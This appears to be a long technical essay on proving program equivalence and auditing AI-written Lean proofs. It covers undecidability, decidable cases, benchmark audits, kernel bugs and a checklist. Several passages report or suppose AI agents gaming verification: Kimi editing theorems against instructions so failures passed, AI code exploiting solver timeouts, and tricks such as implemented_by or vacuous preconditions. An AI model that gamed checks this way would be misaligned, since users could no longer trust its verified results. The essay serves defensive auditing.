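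Solvers can time out on easy steps. In one of Quokka's examples, c and y both start at zero, and each loop iteration adds one to both. The model proposed the invariant c = y, which is correct and needs no lemma, but the solver timed out.

Lemmas can slow a solver down. The lemma about `sumA` holds for every l and a, so the solver has to choose which lists and numbers to substitute. Each substitution can produce new expressions that match other lemmas, which leads to more substitutions. Solvers therefore limit the depth of these substitutions, but they miss the one they need if the limit is too low and run out of time if it is too high. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) identifies these substitutions as the main reason that verifiers of this kind fail or run slowly. Its extension of Verus, a verifier for Rust, lets users choose which lemmas the solver can use in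 each proof.

A sign of this kind of trouble is that reordering the code without changing its meaning changes the outcome. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, found significant instability in all three software domains they examined, and more of it in queries that took longer on average. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) changes how the solver counts the depth of substitutions, which reduced unstable outcomes by 94% on a set of queries known to be unstable.

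After a timeout, it is reasonable to try another solver or reorder the definitions, and one successful run is enough if the claim has stayed the same. Writing out the intermediate steps of the proof is more reliable. Erkok had to write them out to prove gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a).

### Why no checker can decide every pair

Better tools will reduce the number of timeouts but can't eliminate them. To see why, let M be any program that takes no input, and consider these two functions on natural numbers:

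```
P(n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has halted by then:  return 1
    otherwise:                return 0

Z(n):  return 0
```

Both functions terminate, since P simulates at most n steps. If M halts at step 1,000, P returns 0 for every n below 1,000 and 1 from then on, so P and Z differ. If M never halts, P always returns 0. P and Z are therefore equal exactly when M never halts.

A procedure that decided equivalence for every pair could decide whether any given program halts by comparing P with Z. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Suppose halts(p) determined whether a program p halts when given its own text as input. We could then write a program D that takes p, runs forever if halts(p) is true, and stops if it is false. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is impossible.

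Showing that two terminating programs differ is easier than showing that they are equal. We can run both programs on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and so on, and we will eventually reach any input on which they differ. If they are equal, the search never ends, and we never know whether to stop.

No other search can confirm every equality either. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for a difference, and one of the two would always finish. That would decide equivalence, which no procedure can do.

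A computer can search for equalities by listing all the proofs in a given logic one by one. If the logic proves only true statements, some true equalities must have no proof in it. Otherwise, running this search alongside a search for an input on which the two functions differ would decide whether any pair is equal, which no algorithm can do.

#### How undecidable the problem is

Logicians classify such problems by the form of the question. A *Π₁* question asks whether a test that always terminates succeeds for every n. A *Π₂* question asks whether for every n there is some m for which such a test succeeds. Matos (2006), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, places equivalence in both classes, depending on the programs:

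- **Primitive recursive programs** are those that can be written with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Equivalence is Π₁-complete, which means that it is a Π₁ question and that every other Π₁ question can be translated into it. The proof uses a pair like P and Z.
- **Partial recursive programs** are arbitrary programs, which may run forever. Equivalence here means that on every input, both run forever or both return the same result. This is Π₂-complete.

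For the Π₂ result, take any program f and let g(x) run f(x), discard the result and return 0. Then g equals Z, the program that always returns 0, exactly when f terminates on every input. If f runs forever on 5, g and Z differ on that input, but no finite run of g can confirm this. So for arbitrary programs, search can't reliably find either equalities or differences.

Partial equivalence is easier to refute. A counterexample is an input on which both programs terminate with different results, and a search that gradually gives each input more steps will find one if it exists. Adding a termination requirement raises the problem from Π₁ to Π₂.

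Equivalence problems for infinite data fall into the same two classes. *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects* (Endrullis, Hendriks and Bakhshi, 2018) cites a Π₁-completeness result for definitions that are certain to produce every element, and proves Π₂-completeness for several ways of comparing programs in the lambda calculus, the theory behind functional languages.

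Equivalence can be undecidable even without recursion. Matos notes that for every primitive recursive function there is a polynomial with integer coefficients that has a zero exactly when the function does. A program without loops or recursion can evaluate such a polynomial on its inputs and return 1 if the result is 0, and 0 otherwise. No procedure can decide for every polynomial whether this program always returns 0. An SMT solver may therefore time out on non-recursive programs that multiply integers of unlimited size.

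### A true equality that a theory cannot prove

The argument from the two searches shows that unprovable equalities exist but doesn't produce one. To construct an example, let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. T could be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or the logic of a proof assistant. Proofs are finite texts, so we can number them, and a program can check whether a given number encodes a valid proof. This gives the following function:

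```
Q(n):
    if n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T:  return 1
    otherwise:                           return 0
```

Q always terminates because checking a finite text takes finitely many steps. If T is consistent, no proof of 0 = 1 exists, so Q always returns 0 and equals Z.

But saying that Q(n) = Z(n) for every n amounts to saying that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. T therefore can't prove that Q equals Z. Lemmas, a more capable AI system or a longer time limit won't help as long as the proof has to be in T.

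If we add "T is consistent" as an axiom, the stronger theory can prove the equality in a few lines. But the stronger theory has its own version of Q, which checks for proofs of 0 = 1 from the enlarged set of axioms, and the theory can't prove that this version equals Z. Adding another axiom, that the stronger theory is consistent, leads to the same problem.

Each addition is also another assumption the user must trust. If T were inconsistent, the stronger theory would still prove that Q equals Z, even though Q would return 1 on some enormous number.

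#### Provers whose induction is too weak

Some automatic provers reach their limits far sooner. Those described in an earlier section can't show that x + 0 = x + x implies x = 0. A similar example for lists x, y and z is that x ++ z = y ++ z implies x = y. A person would first show that x and y have the same length and then compare them element by element.

*Quantifier-free induction for lists* (2023) proves that induction on formulas without "for all" or "there exists" can't establish this fact, even if each induction step can add several elements. *Subsystems of Open Induction* (2025) gives more examples for provers that restrict induction formulas even more.

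A prover can prove more claims when it can use the result of one induction inside another. Hetzl and Vierling show that for every fixed limit on this nesting, there is a claim that cannot be proved within the limit but can be proved with one more level.

These are limits of particular provers, so when a prover gets stuck on a fact that looks easy on paper, it is worth trying a proof assistant with unrestricted induction.

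### Proving equality one input at a time

T can prove Q(0) = 0, and also Q(1) = 0, Q(2) = 0 and every other single case, because each is a finite computation. It can't combine these infinitely many proofs into one proof for all n. Lengyel (2026), in *Pointwise provable equality and the failure of composition*, shows what goes wrong if we treat programs as interchangeable whenever T proves them equal at each input separately. In simplified form, the counterexample uses three functions:

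```
same(n):  return n

keep(n):
    if Q(n) = 0:  return n
    otherwise:    run forever

search(x):
    try p = 0, 1, 2, ... and return the first p with Q(p) = 1
```

For each particular n, T can prove by computation that Q(n) is 0, and therefore that `keep(n) = same(n)`. By the input-by-input standard, we should be able to replace `keep` with `same` in any larger program.

T can prove that keep(search(x)) never returns, because if `search` ever returned a number p, then Q(p) would be 1 and `keep` would run forever. After the replacement, the program is same(search(x)), which does the same as search(x). T can no longer prove that the program never returns, because that would require proving that Q is never 1, which T can't do.

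Two papers from 1989 and 1991 built algebraic systems on the assumption that such replacements were safe. Lengyel proves that they are safe in a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic if and only if the theory proves every true Π₁ statement. No such theory proves all of these statements if a program can list its axioms. A single proof that covers all inputs doesn't have this problem.

The counterexample depends on `search` running forever. If the inner program returns some number m, T can prove this by following the run, and then use the equality of the outer programs at m. But even for terminating programs, an equivalence certificate needs a single theorem that covers every input. Separate proofs of equality for lists of each length from 0 to 50 don't prove the general claim, however regular they look.

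### Programs for which equivalence is decidable

Undecidability applies to a whole class of programs, and in smaller classes a procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. In the simplest class, programs always terminate and take inputs of fixed size, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, which is too many to test one by one, but an SMT solver can often reason about them together. This class excludes lists and trees of unlimited size, the usual reason for using recursion.

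In *Algorithmic Verification of Single-Pass List Processing Programs*, Alur and Černý (2010) showed that equivalence is decidable for a class of programs that handle lists of any length. These programs go through a list once, from front to back, and build their output from a fixed number of pieces. They can compare elements for equality and order but can't calculate with them. The class includes common functions for inserting, deleting and reversing, and a program that uses a loop with pointers can be compared with one that uses recursion.

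The procedure looks for a position at which the two outputs differ. It simulates both programs on the same unknown list and guesses, for each piece of output, whether it will come before that position, contain it or come after it. A counter goes up whenever the first program places an element before the position and down whenever the second program does. If the counter ends at zero, both programs are at the same position. The procedure stores only which of the remembered elements are equal and which are larger, not their values. This leaves a machine with finitely many states and one counter, for which the question is decidable. Separate checks cover outputs of different lengths and inputs on which only one program returns a result.

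Many of the programs discussed so far fall outside this class:

- `sumR` and `sumA` add elements together.
- `maxR` compares an element with the result of its own recursive call, and callers in this class may not test a returned value.
- `uniqR` has to remember arbitrarily many elements to recognise repetitions.
- Sorting by value needs more than one pass.

The class also forbids copying a piece of output. For strings over a finite alphabet, *On Streaming String Transducers and HDT0L Systems* (Filiot and Reynier, 2014) proves that equivalence remains decidable without this restriction.

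For more expressive functions, whether equivalence can be decided soon becomes an open question. *Polyregular functions* on strings can, for example, replace every letter of a word with the whole word, so the output can be as long as the square of the input's length. *The Equational Theory of Rational String-to-String Functions* (2026), from November, still lists their equivalence as not known to be decidable.

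*Polyregular equivalence is undecidable in higher-order types* (Bojańczyk, Fabiański and Stefański, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent in a language where inputs may be functions, even though the language has no recursion and every program terminates. The proof uses the undecidable problem of whether a given set of coloured tiles can cover some square so that neighbouring edges match and two opposite corners have prescribed tiles. For a given set of tiles, one program takes a size n and a function that assigns a tile to each position, and checks whether the result is a valid tiling. The other program always returns false. The two are equivalent exactly when no valid tiling exists.

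The exercise on summing f(i) also takes a function as input, but Stainless decided almost all of those submissions. Undecidability means that no single procedure can decide every pair in a class, so it doesn't show that any particular pair is hard.

### Do these limits matter for ordinary code?

For code whose author isn't trying to defeat the checker, the evidence suggests that the practical barrier is finding lemmas. A short argument about common divisors proves that the two `gcd` algorithms the checker failed on are equal, and the simple prover in Hetzl and Wong's experiment completed most proofs once it had the right induction formulas. The proofs about lists and numbers in the earlier sections don't use anything close to the full strength of Peano arithmetic, let alone that of the logic of Lean or Rocq.

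An adversary can choose a hard pair deliberately. This candidate uses the function P from above:

```
sumX(l):
    if P(length(l)) = 1:  return 0
    otherwise:            return sumR(l)
```

`sumX` always terminates, and it equals `sumR` if and only if M never halts. The adversary could choose an M that halts after a trillion steps, so that the fault appears only on lists with at least a trillion elements. M could instead search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, in which case proving the equivalence means proving the conjecture. It is possible that nobody, including the adversary, knows whether such a candidate is correct.

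A reader would find the simulation of M suspicious in a program that adds up a list, but an adversary could disguise it in a larger program. An AI system under pressure to get its code accepted could exploit timeouts without understanding the theory. It would only need to learn that complicated code makes the checker time out and that someone then approves the code anyway.

The safe policy is therefore to certify a candidate only when its equivalence to the reference has been proved. A timeout never counts as a pass, however many tests the candidate has passed and however plausible the explanation for the timeout. An adversary who submits `sumX` is then refused a certificate and gains nothing, provided that the checker limits the time it spends on each candidate.

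This policy rejects some correct programs and would have withheld certificates from 483 correct submissions in the student study. Milovančević and Kunčak accept this and argue that leaving a program unclassified is better than misclassifying it, because a person then knows which programs to inspect. With students, that inspection takes an instructor's time, and rejecting a correct answer is unfair. With AI-written code, the user can keep running the reference and ask for a simpler candidate, or for the missing lemmas, until a proof succeeds.

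## Checking what an accepted proof establishes

If an AI agent delivers a rewritten program with a Lean file and Lean accepts the file, the user knows that some theorem follows from some definitions. The user still has to check whether the reference is right, the theorem is the intended one, the proof is complete, and the proved program is the one that will run. The user also has to consider what comparing results leaves out.

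### Is the reference right?

If the reference implementation has a mistake, a candidate proved equivalent to it has the same mistake. The best evidence on how common such mistakes are comes from an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. Each task has an English description and a human-written reference specification that defines in logic which results are correct. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* using three AI agents, one each on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

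Each system wrote its own specification from the description, without seeing the reference specification, and then tried to prove the two specifications equivalent. It also wrote a program from the reference specification and tried to prove that the program meets that specification. Instead of a proof, a system could submit a claim that no proof was possible, with an argument or a counterexample.

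The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. In 48 of them, the mistake was a slip in writing Lean, most often an "and" in place of an "if". For example, "if n is positive, the result has n elements" might be written as "n is positive and the result has n elements". The second version is false for n = 0 whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it for every n. In another 21 tasks, the specification was based on a misreading of the description.

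Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. GPT-5.4 certified programs for 105 tasks, but 33 of these had a flawed reference or helper definition. The other 72 were among the 78 feasible tasks with a sound reference, a success rate of 92.3%. Opus solved 70 of the 78 and Kimi solved 53. For the two stronger systems, a wrong reference was a more common problem than failure to find a proof.

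Equivalence proofs between specifications also failed when neither specification was wrong. For 13 tasks, the reference was sound but none of Claude's specifications matched it, because the task description allowed several readings. For example, it might be unclear whether a list has to be in a particular order or what should happen on unusual inputs. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write out all the admissible readings of the 105 tasks for which it had not yet matched the reference, even with the improved prompt. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced were equivalent to a reference.

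Two of Claude's successful equivalence proofs were worthless. CLEVER's theorem is that a program meets one specification on all inputs if and only if it meets the other on all inputs. If each specification is impossible to satisfy on some input, no program meets either, and the theorem holds even if one specification is about sorting and the other about prime numbers. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

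#### What carries over to an executable reference

CLEVER's references are logical specifications, which can allow several results for an input, or none. An executable reference such as `sumR` returns exactly one result on every input where it terminates, so on those inputs the requirement to match it can always be met and fully determines the result.

Misreadings of the task do carry over, as do some slips with Lean's arithmetic, such as forgetting that 3 - 5 is 0 for natural numbers. Ambiguity takes a different form, because an executable reference fixes the behavior in every case the task leaves open, including cases its author never considered. A correct candidate that behaves differently in one of those cases will fail. A completed proof is also no evidence that the reference is right, since a model given the reference can copy its mistakes.

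A reference can also be wrong after years of use. Yamashita (2026), in *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, describes 17 bugs in the core of the programming language Clojure that had apparently not been reported before. Yamashita modelled integer and bit operations in Lean to look for counterexamples, and compared Clojure's collections with Java's by running the same operations on both. The main tree structure behind Clojure's maps showed no mismatch in 3 million operations, and the bugs were in the less prominent code around it.

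An AI agent can also try to prove a reference wrong. Ye and colleagues had agents do this while building the Vero benchmark and found 38 defective specifications this way. In one repository, a specification for decoding Base64 text required the program to accept "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A", a range that includes "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict. For an executable reference, the user can choose a few properties it should have and ask an agent to prove or refute them. For `sumR`, one such property is that the sum of two joined lists equals the sum of the first plus the sum of the second.

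### Does the theorem state the intended claim?

The Xena Project, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, proposes four tests for AI-written Lean, the first of which is to compare the formal statement with the informal one. Its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all 0.

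That mistake is fairly harmless because a false statement has no proof. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove.

**Preconditions.** A theorem whose precondition no input satisfies is true of every program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how a model formalised the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, but the model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. This theorem has the same defect:

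```
theorem candidate_correct (l : List Int) (h : l.length < 0) :
    candidate l = sumR l
```

If a theorem's precondition requires a list to have negative length, the theorem holds for any candidate, because no such list exists. In practice, the contradiction may arise from several conditions combined. The user can rule it out by proving that some ordinary inputs satisfy the precondition. This proof doesn't rule out a precondition that is too narrow, such as one that limits the length to 50, so the user also has to compare the precondition with the inputs callers can send.

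**Quantifiers.** The claim "for every list l there is a number k such that candidate(l) = sumR(l) + k" is true of every candidate, because k can be whatever the difference is for that list, so proving it does not show that the candidate matches sumR.

Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents small Lean files that prove absurd claims without any invalid step. One proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number type that contains only 0, and another proves it after redefining the plus sign. A third proves that 1 is prime, using a definition that omits the requirement that primes be at least 2. Lean and a separate kernel accept all three, so the only way to find the problems is to read the statements and definitions.

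An equivalence theorem can have the same problems. Its `sumR` might be a function the agent wrote itself, or its result type might have only one value, in which case all programs agree. The theorem's equality sign also matters. In Lean, `=` is the logic's own equality, while `==` runs a comparison function that the file can define to always return true. Ye and colleagues screen for a similar trick, in which one line makes every "at most" comparison between floating-point numbers true. A high priority setting makes Lean use that line even in parts of the repository the agent never touched.

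Checking the definitions can be a lot of work in mathematics. For example, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's main library, according to the Xena Project. Equivalence claims are usually much easier to check. The user has to read the theorem, the reference, the precondition and the data types, but not the candidate's code or the lemmas.

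The last step is to compare the theorem with the advertised claim, such as "formally verified" in a program's documentation. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and the Xena Project reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the Xena tests to the site's own 26 Lean files and found 13 statements on its pages that went beyond what the files proved.

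It is safest if the user, or a tool the user trusts, writes the theorem before the agent starts.

### Is the proof complete?

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it compiles the file with only a warning. An author can also add any statement as an axiom, even 2 + 2 = 5, with no warning. The command `#print axioms` shows both, because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through lemmas. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so any other name in the list needs an explanation.

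The list of axioms doesn't show whether the agent changed the theorem. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited text it had been told to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then added a check that restored the original text and made Kimi continue from there.

#### Vero's safeguards

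Ye and colleagues protect Vero in three ways:

- **A fresh copy.** The grader takes only the text between certain markers from the agent's files and inserts it into an untouched copy of the repository. Any change to a specification or a fixed definition disappears.
- **A list of permitted axioms.** The grader rejects proofs that use anything except the three standard axioms, unless the benchmark's curators have approved another for that repository.
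- **A search for suspicious definitions.** Fixed rules and a language model look for declarations that make theorems trivially true, such as the comparison that always holds.

The list of axioms led to 368 rejections, most of them involving `native_decide`, a command that proves a claim by compiling and running code instead of having the kernel check each step. GPT-5.5 used it to prove that encoding and then decoding any of the 58 digits in a number format returns the same digit. The claim is true and the command is a legitimate part of Lean, but such a proof depends on the compiler being correct.

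Users can get similar protection from comparator, a tool that takes the theorem from one file and the proof from another. Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows comparator's settings. Users can specify which theorems to check and which axioms to permit, and they can turn on a second kernel.

The remaining Xena tests are whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel agrees. The blog's author compiles AI-written Lean in a sandbox because it could delete files on the computer. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this way required a borrowed machine with 96 cores. The Lean version also matters. When Artificial Wasteland switched to the newest release, two of its 26 files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others depended on an axiom that the site's pages had not listed.

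A second check of the finished proof is useful even if you trust the kernel. One of Sonny's files uses a debugging option to switch off the kernel's check. The file compiles and lists no axioms, although its theorem is 2 + 2 = 5. Rechecking the stored proof with a kernel exposes the error.

#### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows, including the equivalence of any two programs. This account follows de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

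In Lean, a data type can contain itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type. If the type in the middle (here, the list) had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression the file supplied for that parameter. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of False. Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the kernel, but Lean files can contain programs that send declarations to the kernel directly.

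Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. More worryingly, the "disproof" had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report, and the proof passed only the older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

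Comparator didn't prevent the exploit either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which advises users who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda too. Comparator does stop some other attacks, such as those using a kernel bug found a week earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug could be exploited only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel.

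A second kernel is worth using because it can catch errors that a proof assistant's own kernel lets through, although an attacker who knows a bug in each can sometimes combine them. De Moura's postmortem reports that an AI system specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Two days before the postmortem was published, and a few days after the "disproof", Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught such an error.

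Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` has rechecked a project with Lean's own kernel and four others. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. But Kimi changed theorems against its instructions. For now, comparing the theorem with the original is probably a more important check on an agent's work than rechecking the proof with several kernels.

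### Is the proved program the one that runs?

If the production code is in another language, the proof is about a translation, which may treat numbers or memory differently. An AI translator can also omit an error path without making any proof fail. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

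In an equivalence proof, a mistake like this could hide the faults the user is looking for. A model with information about what the candidate is supposed to do might correct the candidate's faults while translating it, then prove the corrected version equal to the reference.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend a translator with fixed rules, because correcting a wrong rule corrects every translation that uses it. They also suggest compiling the translation and running both it and the original on the same generated inputs. This finds ordinary translation mistakes but can miss one that only rare inputs trigger.

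#### Compilation

Programs written in Lean need no translation, but the compiled code can still differ from the definition used in the proof. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a function that extracts a substring. For a one-byte substring at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the string, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

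Ilunga used `native_decide` to bring the compiled result into a proof, where it contradicted the definition. Lean then accepted a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, only a few lines long, that relied on this contradiction. The list of axioms reveals this use of `native_decide`, but it doesn't reveal the mismatch in an ordinary proof about a program that uses the string function. Such a proof could be complete and correct while the compiled program returned something else. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report, but all stable versions up to 4.33.1 have it.

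#### Code replaced at run time

Lean also allows an author to attach different code to a function deliberately:

```
@[implemented_by fastSum]
def candidate (l : List Int) : Int := sumR l

theorem candidate_correct (l : List Int) :
    candidate l = sumR l := rfl
```

In the logic, `candidate` is a copy of `sumR`, so the proof takes one word. When the program runs, Lean instead calls `fastSum`, which can be any function of the right type. The theorem is the intended one, the proof adds no axioms, and every kernel accepts it.

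Ye and colleagues encountered this trick in a repository for finding shortest paths. The submitted function was defined as "the minimum cost, if there is one", which can't be executed but makes the optimality proofs trivial. The code that ran was a real algorithm attached to this definition. Its results matched the reference's on 20,440 generated graphs, so testing did not reveal that the proofs were about the definition and not the algorithm. Vero now rejects any submission that uses `implemented_by` in the files where agents write their code.

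Users should search for this attribute and for `extern`, which attaches code from outside Lean. A safer alternative is `csimp`, which lets the compiler replace one function with another when a theorem proves them equal. Users should also build the deployed program from the same files that the kernels checked.

### What equality of results leaves out

If all these checks succeed, the proof excludes any hidden trigger that changes the result on an allowed input. Suppose someone has added a trigger to the candidate:

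```
sumT(l):
    if trigger(l):  return 0
    otherwise:      return sumR(l)
```

The theorem is that sumT(l) = sumR(l) for every list l. On a list that sets off the trigger, `sumT` returns 0, so the theorem implies that `sumR` returns 0 on that list too. The trigger therefore either never fires or makes no difference to the result. Suppose it fires when the head of the list is a secret number K other than 0. Then `sumT` returns 0 on the list [K] while `sumR` returns K, so the theorem is false and has no valid proof. A valid proof therefore rules out this trigger without anyone having to guess K, which a million random tests would almost certainly miss.

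If the trigger compares a hash of the head with a stored value, the prover will probably time out, because it would have to reason about every number with that hash. The user then withholds the certificate.

This argument doesn't cover a trigger that is already in the reference, fires only on inputs the precondition excludes, or depends on something the translation leaves out, such as the date. It also doesn't cover a trigger that does harm without changing the result.

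**Running time, memory and stack depth.** The proof that `sumA` equals `sumR` holds even if only one of them crashes on a long list. In Vero, agents replaced a fast algorithm with one that tries every possibility, and their proofs were valid. Such differences are a security problem if an outsider can choose the input, because a single long list could stop the service. The user can measure the candidate's speed and memory use, and can also make the program count its steps and then prove an upper limit on that count.

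An equivalence proof would allow an AI system to replace a safe password check with a faster one that leaks the password through its running time. The safe version always examines every character, while the faster one stops at the first wrong character. They return the same results, but the faster one takes slightly longer when more of the initial characters are right. An attacker who can measure this can find a 16-byte secret one byte at a time, with at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

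**Side effects.** A candidate could return the correct sum and also send the list to another computer. If the translation keeps only the returned value, the proof will still succeed. One remedy is to include files, messages and changes to memory in the result, as the translated C loop in an earlier section did by returning the array along with the total. Another is to run the program without access to the network or to files it doesn't need.

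**Copied vulnerabilities.** If the reference builds a database command by pasting in user input, an attacker can insert their own commands. A candidate that produces the same database command for every input has the same weakness, and repairing only the candidate would make the equivalence proof fail. Anyone relying on the proof also needs a separate security review, and should repair the reference before asking for a new proof.

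### A checklist

1. Test the reference on ordinary and extreme inputs, compare it with an independent program, and prove a few properties it should have.
2. Read the theorem, the reference, the precondition and the data types. Prove that typical inputs satisfy the precondition.
3. Insert the agent's work into a clean copy that contains the original theorem and reference, and compile it in a sandbox.
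4. Look for `sorry` and unexpected axioms.
5. Recheck the proof with at least two up-to-date kernels.
6. Check the translation, search for code replaced at run time, and build the deployed program from the checked files.
7. Measure time, memory and stack use. Review side effects, timing leaks and the security of the reference separately.
8. Record the versions of all tools, and repeat the audit when the code or the tools change.

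### Does the audit only move the trust elsewhere?

Every proof depends on something that nobody has proved, so a sceptic would be partly right to object that the user has only replaced trust in the candidate with trust in a reference, a theorem, several kernels, a compiler and a processor.

Lean's newest kernels require less trust. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel like the one that Kumar's file exploited. But the official Lean kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler, so a second kernel, con-ron, implements the same algorithm in Rust, in the hope that the two compilers don't have the same bug.

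The remaining parts are easier to check than the candidate. A kernel stays the same size whether it checks a program of ten lines or a million, and many people use it and look for bugs in it. Fixing a kernel bug helps everyone who uses the kernel, whereas reviewing one AI-written program helps little with the next. Rechecking is usually fast, too. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. However, De Moura warns that the current method doesn't scale to the largest AI-written projects, some of which exceed ten million lines.

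The reference and the theorem don't get this kind of public scrutiny, so their reliability depends on the user. If an AI system writes them along with the candidate, the translation and the proof, and nobody reads the reference or the theorem, the proof may show only that the candidate and the reference contain the same mistake.
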